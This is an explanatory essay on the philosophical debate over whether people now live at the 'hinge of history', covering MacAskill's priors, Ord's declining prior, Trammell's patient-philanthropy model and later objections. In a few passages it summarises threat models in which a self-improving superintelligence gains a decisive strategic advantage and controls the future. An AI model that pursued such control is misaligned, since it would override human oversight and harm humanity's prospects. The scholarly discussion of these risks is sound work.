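# Are we living at the hinge of history? The debate between William MacAskill, Toby Ord and others

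## What it means to live at the most influential time

The "hinge of history" is the idea that people alive now, or in the next few centuries, have an unusually large influence over everything that comes after them. The phrase comes from the British moral philosopher Derek Parfit. Most of the debate about it dates from 2019 onward and involves philosophers and economists close to effective altruism, a movement that tries to work out how to do the most good with limited money and time. The idea affects whether they should spend their resources now or save them for others to use later. The Oxford philosopher William MacAskill, a founder of the movement, made the idea precise and argued that it is probably false, first in a 2019 post on the Effective Altruism Forum and then in *Are we living at the hinge of history?* (2020), a chapter for a volume on Parfit's legacy. Toby Ord, another Oxford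 philosopher, and several others replied, mostly about how improbable the idea is to begin with.

Parfit made the claim at least three times. In *Reasons and Persons* (1984), he wrote that "the next few centuries will be the most important in human history". In the second volume of *On What Matters* (2011), he wrote "We live during the hinge of history", citing the speed of change over the last two centuries and the powers we will soon have over our surroundings, ourselves and our successors. He thought that if humanity acts wisely, it will survive this period and could spread through the galaxy. At the Oxford Union in 2015, he said it now seemed fairly likely to him that the observable universe holds no other intelligent beings, in which case this may be the critical period in the history of the universe.

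He never defended any of this at length. In the books, as MacAskill notes, he asserts it while discussing other topics. He did give one short argument in the 2015 talk: a large asteroid or some other disaster could end human history, and settling other planets would protect us from many such disasters, so the most dangerous time is before we have spread out.

These remarks assume that an event is important to the extent that it changes the far future. *The Case for Longtermism* (Greaves 2019) starts from the idea that all the consequences of an action matter equally, whenever and wherever they occur. Civilization might last for billions of years and settle trillions of solar systems, in which case most of what matters lies in the far future. Longtermism is the view that our effects on that future matter most, or are at least a main moral priority. Most events are unimportant by this standard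 because they make no difference billions of years later.

### Two views that would make the claim true

The *Time of Perils* view takes its name from the astronomer Carl Sagan's *Pale Blue Dot* (1994). Sagan imagined civilizations on many planets discovering science, gaining the power to destroy themselves, and then either limiting that power or perishing. On this view, humanity entered its dangerous period with nuclear weapons, and the danger will grow once people can engineer pathogens able to kill everyone. Theurgent danger would pass within a few centuries, either because humanity becomes wise enough to manage its technology or because people live on many planets. Ord develops the view in *The Precipice* (2020). He estimates the total existential risk this century, meaning the risk of extinction or some other permanent ruin of humanity's prospects, at about one in six. Almost two-thirds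 of that risk comes from misaligned superintelligence, which is AI far more capable than humans whose goals conflict with ours.

MacAskill points out that a high risk would make this the hinge only if the risk later fell. If humanity faced a one-in-six chance of extinction every century, it could expect to last only about six centuries, so preventing any single catastrophe would not secure an enormous future. People alive now must also be able to reduce the risk, or it would have no bearing on what they should do.

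The other view is *value lock-in*, the idea that some technology will soon let whoever is alive at the time, or whatever is in control, fix the values that govern civilization from then on. MacAskill associates it with the philosopher Nick Bostrom, author of *Superintelligence* (2014), and the AI theorist Eliezer Yudkowsky. In their account, someone builds an AI that can improve its own intelligence. Each improvement makes it better at improving itself further, and within perhaps days or weeks it surpasses the rest of humanity combined. Bostrom argues that the first superintelligence might well gain a "decisive strategic advantage", after which its goals would determine how every resource in the reachable universe is used. If its makers had aligned it with human values, human preferences would determine how those resources are used.

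A person can hold both the Time of Perils view and the lock-in view, and most of Ord's estimate comes from the same technology that worries Bostrom. But the Time of Perils may last for centuries, whereas on the lock-in view almost everything that matters for the fate of the universe happens within a few decades or a century.

### Influentialness

MacAskill defines the *influentialness* of a time as how much expected good one can do then by directly spending a unit of resources, rather than investing it. Expected good is the average over the possible outcomes, each weighted by its probability. He uses influentialness in place of "important" and "critical", which are too vague to test.

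The definition has some odd results, which MacAskill accepts. It concerns what people can do, whether or not they do it. Suppose someone in 1910 knew what Hitler would become and could have talked him out of entering politics, but chose not to. That person would count as highly influential, even though they left history unchanged. Influentialness also depends on what people know. MacAskill imagines a hunter-gatherer who has an opportunity to shape the entire future of the human race but no way of knowing it. He calls this time pivotal but not influential, because the hunter-gatherer cannot turn resources into expected good. We might be in a similar position, and the likely growth of knowledge is one of his main reasons for thinking that later people will be more influential than we are. Influentialness also depends on a person's position. A farmer in the rural Central African Republic may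 have no access to the opportunities that make a year special, so strictly speaking MacAskill ranks people at particular times, not just the times themselves.

MacAskill admits that this version of the claim differs somewhat from Parfit's. Parfit was talking about what the next few centuries will decide, and his remarks don't depend on how much good someone living through them can do with a unit of money.

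MacAskill chose the definition to help decide between spending and saving. Money invested at a real return of 5 percent a year grows about 17,000-fold in 200 years. If the return exceeds the growth rate of the world economy by one percentage point, the investment's share of the economy also grows about sevenfold in that time. Investment here includes time spent recruiting more people with the same altruistic aims. A delay of two centuries loses almost nothing in a future of billions of years. Longtermists therefore have a strong initial reason to wait, and the obvious counterargument would be to show that a unit of resources does far more good if spent now than later.

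He counts only direct spending for the same reason. If investment counted, earlier generations would almost automatically rank as more influential, since they could invest their money and pass a larger sum to whichever later generation had better opportunities.

He illustrates the comparison with an example in which your best option today produces 1 unit of value. You could instead pass the resources to a future person who has a 50 percent chance of an option worth 2 units and a 50 percent chance of one worth only 0.5. The expected value of passing them on is 0.5 × 2 + 0.5 × 0.5 = 1.25, so you should pass them on. If the chance of the better option were only 10 percent, the expected value would be 0.65, and you should spend the resources yourself. The break-even chance is one in three. You use your own probabilities in this calculation, even if the future person will have better evidence.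 Better judgment counts in the same way as better options. If you have a 60 percent chance of making the right decision and the future person has an 80 percent chance, with 1 unit at stake, you should give up as much as 0.2 units to have that person decide.

The example leaves out growth. At 5 percent a year, and ignoring diminishing returns and the risk of loss, waiting becomes the better choice again after nine years, even in the 0.65 case. So waiting can still be right even if the present is somewhat more influential than the future.

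### Trammell's model

The framework comes from Philip Trammell, an economist then at Oxford's Global Priorities Institute, whom MacAskill thanks as an influence on the chapter. In his basic model, the good that philanthropists do in a year depends on how much they spend, how fast the returns to extra spending diminish, and a scale factor for how good the year's opportunities are, which is influentialness. Trammell called it "hingeyness", which MacAskill thought sounded unserious. A discount rate then reduces the weight of later years to account for the chance that saved money will never serve its intended purpose, because humanity has died out, someone has seized the fund, or its trustees have drifted from the founder's values.

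Trammell drew a rule of thumb from the model in an interview, *Phil Trammell on how becoming a 'patient philanthropist' might allow you to...* (Wiblin, Lempel and Harris, 2020). If each doubling of a year's spending adds the same amount of good, and the present is a typical time, patient philanthropists as a group should spend a share of their assets each year equal to the discount rate. At a discount rate of 1 percent, they should spend 1 percent and invest the rest. If this year were instead ten times as influential as every later year, but the other assumptions held, the right share would rise to only about 9 percent.

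MacAskill includes the risk of extinction or lock-in in the discount rate, not in influentialness. Rejecting the hinge claim therefore does not settle when to spend. Someone can believe that later people would be more influential than we are if they get the chance, and still want to spend quickly because they may not get it.

### The full claim and the restricted claim

MacAskill assesses the claim that we are "among the very most influential people ever", out of an astronomical number who will ever live. One way to make this exact is to say that we are among the million most influential. The claim requires a vast future as well as a high rank, so it would be false if humanity died out in 2100, however much had depended on the preceding decades. MacAskill thinks Parfit would have accepted a conditional version, that we have this rank if civilization survives the next few centuries. Parfit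 presumably did not think our destruction extremely likely, so MacAskill infers that Parfit would have given the full claim a probability above 10 percent. MacAskill's own starting probability is many orders of magnitude lower.

MacAskill also narrows Parfit's "next few centuries" to our own lifetimes. If the decisive century is the twenty-third, Parfit was right, but a donor today still has reason to save money for then.

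Gregory Lewis, commenting on the 2019 post, objected that a donor needs to compare the present only with times to which we can pass resources, not with all of history. Nobody can send money to the past, and probably nobody can send it a million years ahead. MacAskill concedes that this is the comparison relevant to action, and he formulates a restricted claim, that we are among the very most influential of the people who will live over the next 1,000 years, who may number from billions to hundreds of billions.

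MacAskill still thinks the full claim is worth discussing. Bostrom and Yudkowsky's account implies it, so doubting the claim means doubting their account, which could change what people do now. Past peaks of influence may also help us predict future ones. And he warns against certainty that no fund could last beyond 1,000 years, since one that did might own a significant fraction of the world's wealth. These are fair reasons to discuss the full claim, but Lewis's point stands, and the restricted claim is the one a donor needs to settle. It has a much higher prior probability, but MacAskill still doubts it because the features that make our age unusual may well persist for centuries.

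### What Trammell recommends

Before MacAskill's post appeared, Trammell (2019) had already treated the hinge as one factor in deciding whether donors should give now or invest. The abstract of Trammell's talk *Philanthropy Timing and the Hinge of History*, given in San Francisco in June 2019, lists three considerations: the expected return, the chance that one's values will change, and whether we live at a time whose best opportunities "will soon vanish".

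In the interview with Wiblin and colleagues, he called the question of the most important century ever a red herring. Invested assets face a steady risk of theft or value drift, so to justify spending now, the present only has to be more influential than other times within the fund's likely lifespan, perhaps the next ten centuries. Even if influence were uniformly high for 400 years, he would still want to invest, because the money would have grown so much by year 350. The case for large spending now therefore depends on this year or decade being unusually influential.

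Trammell's main argument for patience relies on other people being impatient. Suppose investments return 6 percent a year while helping someone becomes 4 percent more expensive each year. The 2-point gap exists because people care less about their own later welfare, and about their descendants, than about themselves now. A philanthropist who weighs all times equally can earn that gap every year, and it compounds. Trammell also applied the argument to a deliberately unfavorable case in which global poverty has vanished and the fund can only give to investors in rich countries. If their incomes grow 2 percent a year and the fund grows 4.4 percent, then after 279 years they are about 250 times richer and the fund is about 165,000 times larger. On his assumptions, the gift would then create more welfare than giving the original sum to the world's poorest people today. Those assumptions include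 utilitarianism and that there is no limit to how much money can improve rich people's lives, and many people will doubt the second.

The argument fails if the discount rate exceeds the gap. After a quick look at long-lived foundations and religious orders, Trammell tentatively estimated the combined rate of drift and expropriation at half a percent a year, which gives an institution about 200 years before either happens. He thought effective altruists were spending slightly too much, at about 5 percent of their assets a year. He also thought there was about a one-in-three chance that within five years he would decide he should have recommended less saving.

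In more recent comments on the Effective Altruism Forum, Trammell still favors delaying some, but not all, of the spending that now goes to the global poor. He was responding to *Two arguments against patient philanthropy*, which imagines giving $10 billion directly to poor people, who invest it at 7 percent and hold $8.68 trillion a century later. Trammell replied that in practice recipients would save too little, and that donors should do what is best for people and their descendants, which means being more patient than the recipients would prefer.

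Artificial intelligence was the one large exception he allowed in the interview with Wiblin and colleagues. If transformative AI is likely enough within about a decade, he said, philanthropists should spend a lot now. It might bring catastrophe, or it might make everyone so rich that philanthropy has nothing left to do. He saw considerations on the other side as well: AI could raise the return on saved capital, find better uses for it, and make property rights and institutions far more durable. On balance he favored spending if AI is close and thought the answer ambiguous if it is further off. MacAskill has since argued for holding most philanthropic money until AI progress is at its fastest, in Forethought's *Should Philanthropists Save Their Money for the Intelligence Explosion?*

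## How unlikely is the claim before any evidence?

MacAskill's first argument is that the hinge claim has such a low prior probability that the available evidence is too weak to make it likely. A claim's prior is the probability you should give it before considering the specific evidence for it. He sets the prior using a rule Bostrom named the self-sampling assumption, under which you reason as if you were a random member of all the observers in your reference class, the group you count yourself as belonging to. If a population has n people, your prior probability of being among the m who rank highest on some property is m/n. For example, the prior probability that a given person in Scotland is one of its 100 funniest people is 100 in 5.4 million.

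To apply the rule, he needs to estimate how many people will ever live. Earth should stay habitable for about a billion years, or ten million centuries, which at a billion people per century makes 10,000 trillion people. If humanity also settled 0.1 percent of the Milky Way's hundred billion stars, with as many people around each as on Earth, the total would be a trillion trillion. The prior probability of being among the million most influential people would then be one in a million trillion, roughly the chance of being dealt three royal flushes in a row. Even if only a hundred trillion people are still to come, the probability is one in a hundred million.

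### Fishiness and the strength of the evidence

We rightly believe many things that had a tiny prior probability. If someone shuffles a deck and deals it face up, the order on the table had a prior probability of about 1 in 10⁶⁸, and everyone watching should still believe what they see. Suppose instead that the cards come out in perfect order, two to ace of clubs, then two to ace of diamonds, and so on. MacAskill calls results like this "fishy". A shuffled deck is as likely to produce this order as any other, but perfect order would be quite likely if nobody had shuffled the deck. Even someone who had put the chance of an unshuffled deck at one in a million should now be almost certain that the deck wasn't shuffled.

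MacAskill thinks the hinge claim is fishy because it too has a plausible rival explanation, that we have reasoned badly. Events around us are more vivid than events in the distant past or future. Li Si, urging the ruler of Qin to conquer the other Chinese states, called the opportunity "the one moment in 10,000 ages". People who want more done about extinction risk, as MacAskill and Parfit both did, also have a motive to overstate the risk. In the 2019 post, MacAskill added that people have often exaggerated the dangers of new technology, including trains and bicycles.

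How strong would the evidence have to be? The usual measure is the Bayes factor, which is how many times more probable the evidence is if a claim is true than if it is false. Multiplying the prior odds by the Bayes factor gives the odds after seeing the evidence. To go from a probability of 1 in 100 million to 1 in 10, the odds must rise from about 1 to 100 million to 1 to 9, which takes a factor of about 11 million. MacAskill rounds this to 10 million. (A footnote in his chapter defines the Bayes factor as the probability of the hypothesis given the evidence, divided by the probability of its negation given the evidence. That ratio is the posterior odds. The slip does not affect his calculation.)

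For comparison, a randomized trial that just reaches the usual threshold of statistical significance has a Bayes factor of about 3, and a factor of 100 counts as "decisive". The arguments for the Time of Perils and for value lock-in are informal arguments about future events, without data or well-understood mechanisms to support them, and few outside critics had examined them closely. MacAskill sees no reason to give these arguments much more weight than one good trial, let alone three million times as much.

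The restricted claim, which compares us only with people of the next 1,000 years, needs much less evidence. If 100 billion people live in that time, the prior probability of being among the million most influential is 1 in 100,000. Raising it to 1 in 10 would take evidence with a Bayes factor of about 11,000, which is still a lot to expect from informal arguments.

MacAskill's final estimate was less extreme than these priors. In 2019 he compared centuries instead of people and started with a prior of 1 in 100,000. He guessed that people who were not at the hinge would still have a 1 in 100 chance of seeing evidence as strong as ours, since the rise of Christianity, the Reformation and the world wars must all have seemed decisive at the time. That limits the Bayes factor to 100 and the resulting probability to about 1 in 1,000. He also allowed for general features of our age, such as rapid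 growth and humanity's confinement to one planet, and put the probability that this is the most influential century at 0.1 to 1 percent. He called the range "very made-up and very unstable".

A commenter on the forum later asked how anyone could start from the chapter's two priors, which differ by ten orders of magnitude, arrive at a figure that is not astronomically small, and still confidently rule out figures a thousand times higher. MacAskill answered that the general features of our age should move us a long way from the prior. But getting from the chapter's more generous prior, 1 in 100 million, to even 0.1 percent takes a Bayes factor of 100,000, so anyone who accepts both numbers already thinks that some of the evidence is far stronger than that from a clinical trial.

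The 2019 post also contains a simulation argument, which MacAskill left out of the chapter. Our descendants might run many simulations of the most influential period in their past, so people who seem to live in it should suspect that they are in a simulation and have little effect on the long-run future. Carl Shulman, a researcher whom MacAskill credits as a major influence, replied that the period's real inhabitants would still have most of the influence, so the possibility of being simulated hardly changes the best policy for everyone who seems to live then.

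### Ord's declining prior

Ord agreed that the evidence could not overcome a prior as low as MacAskill's, but in a comment on the 2019 post he objected to the prior itself. MacAskill had spread the probability evenly over a very long future. Ord thought it should decline with time, because some decisive events can happen only once. If humanity dies out or one set of values takes permanent control in the twenty-second century, nothing comparable can happen in the fortieth century.

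If the chance of such an event were the same known number every century, the probability that it *first* happens in a given century would fall exponentially with each later century. We don't know the number, so Ord used Laplace's rule of succession, which starts by treating every value from 0 to 1 as equally likely. After n periods without the event, the probability that it happens in the next one is 1/(n+2). Ord preferred a variant by the statistician Harold Jeffreys, which gives more weight to values near 0 and 1 and yields 1/(2n+2).

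*Homo sapiens* has existed for about 2,000 centuries. If no decisive event has occurred in that time, the probability of one this century is 1 in 2,002 by Laplace's rule and 1 in 4,002 by Jeffreys'. Ord then argued for measuring time in lives instead of years. About a twentieth of all the people who have ever lived are alive now, so the coming century counts as about a twentieth of human history so far. This raises the probability to about 5 percent by Laplace's rule and 2.5 percent by Jeffreys'. Raising 5 percent to 10 percent takes a Bayes factor of only about 2, which informal arguments could plausibly provide.

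MacAskill replied that this felt like watching someone pull a rabbit out of a hat. He found it extraordinary to claim that the fate of the universe is decided at one point in time, that this point is now, and that almost nobody has noticed. He did not think a choice of prior could make the claim less extraordinary. He also had more specific objections.

One objection was that Laplace's rule goes wrong for similar claims. Under the rule, the first human would have had to assign a 50 percent probability to being the strongest person ever, even knowing that billions more people were coming. Ord replied that he would not use the rule there, because it suits cases where the number of people to come is radically uncertain, or where an event at one time rules out the same event later. One person's strength does not prevent a stronger person from being born.

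MacAskill also pointed out that the answer depends on when you start counting, since the origin of mammals, the origin of our species and the industrial revolution all give different values of n. Ord agreed that a vague starting point is a problem, but said it matters less when you count lives, because populations were tiny for most of prehistory. Another commenter added that an even prior needs an arbitrary end date as well as a start date.

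His neatest objection involves a world that will contain exactly three people, all of whom know this. By Laplace's rule, the first has a 1/2 chance of being the most influential. If it isn't the first, the second has a 1/3 chance, and if it isn't the second either, the third has a 1/4 chance. The total is

1/2 + (1/2 × 1/3) + (1/2 × 2/3 × 1/4) = 3/4.

But one of the three has to be the most influential, so their probabilities should add up to 1. The missing quarter is the probability that the event never happens, which makes sense for a lock-in but not for a ranking.

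MacAskill recognized that he and Ord were setting priors over different propositions. Ord was asking how likely it is that an extinction or lock-in event happens this century, while MacAskill was asking how likely it is that we are among the most influential people ever. Treating all the possibilities as equally likely gives inconsistent results when applied to both. MacAskill preferred his own proposition because we know for certain that each population has exactly one most influential member. He also thought it bore more directly on what to do, since a lock-in might be coming that we can't affect.

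Ord replied that the two propositions are still connected. If humanity were going to end in the next century, it would not be surprising if the most influential time were this century or the next. So a tiny prior for the ranking seems to require a tiny prior for extinction and lock-in too, and Ord thought nobody should be able to rule those out by counting people. This is a good objection to the 2019 version of MacAskill's argument, but it has less force against his later version, which makes a vast future part of the claim.

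Ord's prior has a serious problem, because it implies that a decisive event would probably have happened already. By Laplace's rule, the probability of getting through 2,000 centuries without one is only 1 in 2,001. When a commenter asked how likely his prior made a decisive event in the past, Ord answered "Quite high" and admitted that MacAskill's prior did not have this problem. He thought the problem counted against his prior without quite ruling it out.

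The admission also weakens Ord's fallback argument, that you need not fully accept his prior. If you give it a weight of 10 percent and MacAskill's the rest, the probability of a hinge this century is about half a percent. But a commenter asked whether our uneventful past should count against Ord's prior, which made an earlier hinge likely. If time is counted in centuries, a weight of 10 percent assigned before considering the 2,000 uneventful centuries shrinks to about 1 in 18,000 afterward. Ord accepted that this might lessen or even eliminate the effect of giving his prior some weight.

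One commenter argued that history already counts against an even prior over a vast future, which would have made it very unlikely that life would reach the Moon within humanity's first million years, or that the first 10,000 years of farming would lead to the modern world. Someone else replied that priors like Ord's do badly too, since they imply that these things should have happened sooner. The reply also distinguished the first time something happens from the time when there is most of it. The first year in which anyone is named Steve probably comes early in the history of the name, but the year with the most Steves could come at any time. MacAskill added that the Moon landing counts against his prior only if it matters more than what comes later, which he doubts. I think the reply's distinction is right, and that these examples do little to show which prior is better.

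By the end of the exchange, MacAskill had accepted that earlier generations should get more weight, though less than Laplace's rule gives them. Ord described his formula as an illustration of a weaker point, that the prior should decline somehow. He wrote that because the rate of decline was unknown, neither he nor MacAskill could reach his own original conclusion from the prior alone.

### Averaging over possible futures

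William Kiely, another commenter, found a mathematical error in the 2019 post. MacAskill had supposed a 0.01 percent chance that civilization lasts a trillion years, which gives an expected future of at least a million centuries. He concluded that the prior for any one century is 1 in a million, then raised it to 1 in 100,000 by considering only the first tenth of that span. Kiely objected that MacAskill should have worked out the prior for each possible length and averaged those priors, rather than averaging the lengths and dividing 1 by the result.

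Suppose there is a 10 percent chance that humanity dies out this century and a 90 percent chance that it lasts exactly 1,000 centuries. The expected length is about 900 centuries, so the original method gives about 1/900, or 0.11 percent. But if this century is the last, it is certainly the most influential of those remaining. The right calculation is 0.1 × 1 + 0.9 × 1/1,000, or 10.09 percent. More generally, the prior probability that this century is the most influential of those remaining is at least the probability that it is the last.

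MacAskill conceded the error, writing "I think I messed up this bit". He argued instead that being the most influential person in a small population matters much less than being the most influential in an enormous one, so longtermists should consider only enormous futures, where the prior is tiny. He revised the post accordingly in March 2020, and the chapter's version of the claim assumes a vast future.

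Mogensen (2022) objects to this wording in *The hinge of history hypothesis*. Parfit thought our time was critical because humanity might not survive it. But on MacAskill's version, if we knew we lived at the hinge of history, we would also know that humanity would survive for a very long time, so preventing extinction would not be urgent. One fix is to require only that the *expected* future population be astronomical, which allows for a real chance that humanity dies out soon.

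But the prior is then no longer astronomically small. Let N be the number of people, in millions, who are alive now or still to come. For any particular N, the self-sampling assumption gives a probability of 1/N of being among the million most influential. Since we don't know N, we have to average 1/N over the possible values of N, which gives the expected value E(1/N). Using 1/E(N) instead would repeat Kiely's error, and Mogensen credits Kiely with a similar point.

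The two can differ enormously, because small values of N dominate the first and large values dominate the second. In Mogensen's example, there is a 10 percent chance that the present generation of 7.7 billion is the last. In that case N is 7,700, and this possibility alone contributes 0.1 × 1/7,700 to the prior, or about 1 in 77,000. That is thirteen orders of magnitude higher than MacAskill's figure of one in a million trillion.

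One in 77,000 is still low, and raising it to 1 in 10 would take a Bayes factor of more than 8,000. But much of the remaining improbability comes from picking out one million people from the 7.7 billion alive. Someone with money, education and an interest in the far future has reason to expect to rank higher than most.

MacAskill could reply, as he did to Kiely, that the whole increase comes from futures in which humanity dies out and there is no vast population to influence. Kiely answered that humanity might soon face a challenge, such as handing control to advanced AI, that leads to billions of years of flourishing if it goes well and to extinction if it doesn't. The people who fail at it have no vast future population to influence only because they failed. I think this answer succeeds by MacAskill's own definition, which measures influence by what people *could* do, so a generation that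 could have prevented extinction should count as influential even if it failed. But if the extinction were unavoidable, the higher prior would be no reason to spend money now.

Counting past people too would bring the prior back down a little. At least 100 billion people have lived, so the probability of being among the million most influential people of all time is at most 1 in 100,000. Mogensen sets this comparison aside for the same reason as Lewis, and adds that MacAskill himself believes we are more influential than earlier generations.

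### Is it strange to be influential, or only to be early?

Buck Shlegeris, an AI safety researcher, argued in a separate forum post that MacAskill had noticed something strange but misidentified its source. If humanity has a vast future, we are among its earliest members, which is already an astonishing coincidence. Perhaps a tenth of all the people who have lived so far are alive today, so being in the most influential century is only about ten times as surprising as being among the first 100 billion people, which we seem to be anyway.

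There are also ordinary reasons to expect early times to be influential. One disaster could wipe out a small population on a single planet, but it could not reach every part of a civilization spread far across space. Shlegeris therefore argued that someone struck by the coincidence should doubt that we really are early, and suspect instead that the future is short, that we live in a simulation, or that we are badly confused. He added that the same reasoning counts against saving. If money can grow for centuries, the earliest investors have a far better opportunity than almost anyone later, which would be an equally suspicious coincidence.

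MacAskill replied that he saw no reason to build earliness into the prior, when we could start with an even prior and then treat our apparent earliness as evidence. A commenter showed that the two methods must agree. Suppose 10¹⁰⁰ people will ever live, and compare the 10 billion most influential with the 100 billion earliest. A random person has a 1 in 10⁹⁰ chance of being in the first group and a 1 in 10⁸⁹ chance of being in the second. The astronomical numbers cancel in Bayes' theorem, so the probability that an early person is among the most influential is one tenth of the probability that one of the most influential people is early. If half of the most influential people are early, an early person has a 5 percent chance of being one of them.

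MacAskill called this "exactly right". He agreed that our earliness is an enormous update in favor of the hinge claim, though a smaller one than Ord's prior implies. He also agreed that if we spread our confidence over several accounts of how influence changes with time, as we should, it is no longer very unlikely that early people are the most influential. He was still struck that earliness supports the claim far more than the familiar arguments about AI do. Another participant in the discussion thought this comparison meant little. Bacteria have outnumbered humans by a factor of more than 10²⁴, the participant argued, so finding yourself human is an even bigger update, yet we don't need to consider it to decide whether AI is dangerous.

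These concessions greatly weaken the base-rate argument. The tiny prior applies to a person picked at random from all of history, but we already know roughly where in history we appear to be. We need to know how likely the most influential people are to come early, and we can't work that out from the number of people in history.

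## Does influence over the future rise or fall with time?

MacAskill's second argument against the hinge claim is based on how influence has changed so far and doesn't depend on a prior. He argues that comparable people have become more influential over time, mostly because they have known more and had better opportunities. He expects knowledge and opportunities to keep improving, and concludes that the people to whom we could pass our resources will probably be more influential than we are.

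MacAskill asks us to imagine a well-educated European in 1600 with money to give away. This person didn't know that an asteroid or a supervolcano could end humanity, and couldn't have done anything about either. Educated Europeans then believed that witches could summon storms, that mice formed spontaneously in piles of straw, and that a corpse would bleed in the presence of its murderer. They couldn't have known how long the future might be. Most important for MacAskill, they thought slavery was natural and just, and gave women and people of other races and religions a lower moral standing. The donor's idea of a good cause would have been very different from ours, so he thinks the donor should have saved the money for us.

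MacAskill admits that the comparison is less clear-cut for 1920 and 1970, when people could already have known about some of the dangers of new technology. But scientists worked out the idea of nuclear winter only in the 1980s, and their consensus that humans were changing the climate formed only between the 1970s and the 1990s. Population ethics, which asks how to compare outcomes in which different numbers of people exist, became a serious field only after Parfit's *Reasons and Persons* appeared in 1984. MacAskill doubts that, without this field, anyone would have reliably put extinction risk ahead of other causes.

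As a check, he asks whether the trend also holds for people who only want to help their contemporaries. The world has become much richer, which one might expect to have reduced their influence, but in the 1920s nobody could supply cheap lifesaving medicines to the world's poorest people. The 1970s offered some extraordinary bargains, such as smallpox eradication, but donors probably couldn't have picked them out in advance.

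MacAskill supports the second premise by listing what we still don't know. We have no good theory of how to weigh tiny probabilities of enormous value. We don't know how large a disaster it would take to kill everyone, and we are bad at forecasting more than a few years ahead. Parfit thought that non-religious ethics was at a very early stage, which is hard to reconcile with his view that the decisive period has already begun. MacAskill doesn't think we should therefore wait forever, because learning will eventually slow down and each generation that waits has less future left to influence.

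The moral half of the argument assumes that later changes in values are improvements. In the 2019 post, MacAskill accepted that a Victorian who thought morality was a matter of personal values might have done better to spend their money immediately, or to endow a foundation bound to Victorian values. Someone who thinks there are moral truths to discover, as MacAskill is inclined to, has more reason to trust later generations with the money.

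### Shulman's case for decline

Replying to the 2019 post, Carl Shulman argued that influence per unit of resources should mostly fall over time, because a given sum is a larger share of a small world than of a large one. If settling the solar system and settling other galaxies offered equally good chances to fix the course of the future, but billions of times more people were alive for the second, each person would have far less influence then. Another commenter added that our population has to be small compared with the populations that follow it, not just small. If humanity shrank by a fifth every century, later people would each control more of the world but would have fewer successors to affect.

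Earlier events can also pre-empt later ones, as in Ord's declining prior. If extinction or a permanent lock-in had a 1 in 1,000 chance each year, one of them would almost certainly happen within a million years, after which little would be left to decide. In MacAskill's terms, this risk belongs in the discount rate, so it is a reason to spend soon rather than a fall in influence.

Crowding can reduce influence within decades. The first people to work on a neglected problem take the best opportunities, and each later arrival adds less. Shulman argued that founding a field such as AI safety or population ethics does much more good per person than making an established field 1 percent larger. He found it quite plausible that 1960 was a much better time than 2019 to work directly on reducing long-run extinction risk. He said people could have identified the main risks by 1960, because computer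 science pioneers had already discussed the dangers of intelligent machines and many anti-nuclear scientists also feared germ warfare. He thought building a movement would have been an even better use of money then. He also noted that falling influence favors spending early only if influence falls faster than invested money or a movement can grow.

MacAskill conceded that population and pre-emption were powerful considerations that he should have included. He also said that his claim that an altruist a few decades earlier wouldn't have thought of the risks from AI was too strong and "probably just wrong". And he thought there was a pretty good argument for the present being especially influential, because some people now care about the very long-run future, but only a few do.

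But he denied that a vastly larger population rules out a later peak. Influence also requires knowledge and decisions that matter, and if either is missing, influence is zero however small the population. If our efforts to improve the far future did no better than chance until we had computers the size of solar systems, the most influential people would belong to an enormous civilization. Shulman replied that he was comparing expected influence across all the possibilities. The possibility of a later peak doesn't by itself make later influence higher in expectation, just as the possibility of winning millions doesn't make a lottery ticket a good investment.

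Shulman thought a longtermist in 1600 could have helped science and the Enlightenment to grow. MacAskill doubted that anyone at the time could have known this was a good way to influence the distant future. Shulman asked whether longtermism is any more accessible today, since only a narrow circle believes in it, just as only a narrow circle believed in Francis Bacon's program for science in 1600. His point is fair, because MacAskill compares a well-educated person of 1600 with a donor who has unusual knowledge even by today's standards. A fairer comparison would narrow the gap between the two periods, but it probably wouldn't close it, because even the best-informed people of 1600 had no idea how long humanity might last.

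The argument from growing knowledge is therefore convincing over four centuries, but over sixty years crowding may outweigh the gains in knowledge, so the example of 1600 is little help to a donor deciding whether to save for 2050.

### What counts as influence?

Mogensen argues that the upward trend depends on ambiguities in MacAskill's definition. MacAskill says we should calculate expected good with our own probabilities. Given what we know now, someone in 1600 may have had excellent options without realizing it. Mistaken moral beliefs also make a person less likely to do good without limiting how much good they can do. Yet ignorance and bad morals are MacAskill's main reasons for ranking 1600 so low.

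To fix this, Mogensen suggests asking what the person would have chosen, given their own factual and moral beliefs, if they had tried to do the most good through direct spending. We would then use our own beliefs to judge how good that choice was. This preserves MacAskill's ranking, but it requires imagining people in 1600 with an oddly specific goal.

Mogensen finds the distinction between spending and investment harder to fix. MacAskill counts recruiting impartial altruists as investment, so it adds nothing to a period's influence. But he treats spreading values as spending when he says that people in 1600 may have had one good opportunity, to shape lasting values through religious institutions. These positions are consistent, since a campaign against judicial torture, for instance, could change values permanently without creating any impartial altruists. But it's hard to see why anyone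 would draw the line there. One could instead define investment as any use of resources that aims at a distant benefit, but then everything longtermists do would be investment, and they would have no choice to make between spending and investing.

Past people shaped the world we live in, including our goals and abilities, so the claim that they had less influence than we do is surprising. It makes sense only if what they achieved through us counts as a return on investment rather than as direct influence.

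Mogensen also argues that a rising trend in the value of direct spending doesn't by itself favor saving. If spending and investing had always been equally good and had improved together, this would produce the trend MacAskill describes, but a donor today would still have no reason to prefer investing. However, this could happen only if savings lost value before they were spent. If invested resources reach people who can do more good with them, and none are lost, investing is better than spending. The objection is therefore strongest over long periods, in which expropriation or drift becomes likely.

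His last objection uses MacAskill's first argument against his second. MacAskill compares us with people in 1600, 1920 and 1970, but says little about whether people in 1600 were more influential than people in 1300. His evidence is mainly that our era stands out from all earlier ones, and that claim also has a low prior under the self-sampling assumption. MacAskill could answer that if influence has always been rising, every generation has been the most influential so far, so it isn't odd that ours is too. But he would need evidence of a steady rise, and most of the evidence in the chapter is for a recent jump.

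### One planet and fast growth

MacAskill himself accepts two arguments that our time is unusually influential. The first is that everyone still lives on one planet. If humanity settles other solar systems, nearly everyone who ever lives will belong to a civilization spread across many planets, which would be harder to destroy. The world economy is also tiny compared with what it might become, so a given sum is an unusually large share of it. And anyone can now communicate almost instantly with nearly anyone else, whereas a message takes four years to reach the nearest star and 100,000 years to cross the galaxy.

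MacAskill thinks the strongest part of this argument is the small size of today's civilization, and that the safety of other planets matters less. The chance of a major asteroid collision is only about one in a hundred million a year, and even a large impact probably wouldn't kill everyone. Most of the risk in Ord's estimate comes from AI, and a hostile superintelligence that could kill everyone on one planet could probably reach a second. MacAskill also expects the one-planet period to last. Economic growth may slow, leaving us mainly on Earth for thousands or tens of thousands of years. After that, we may stay for a long time within the solar system, where messages take only hours.

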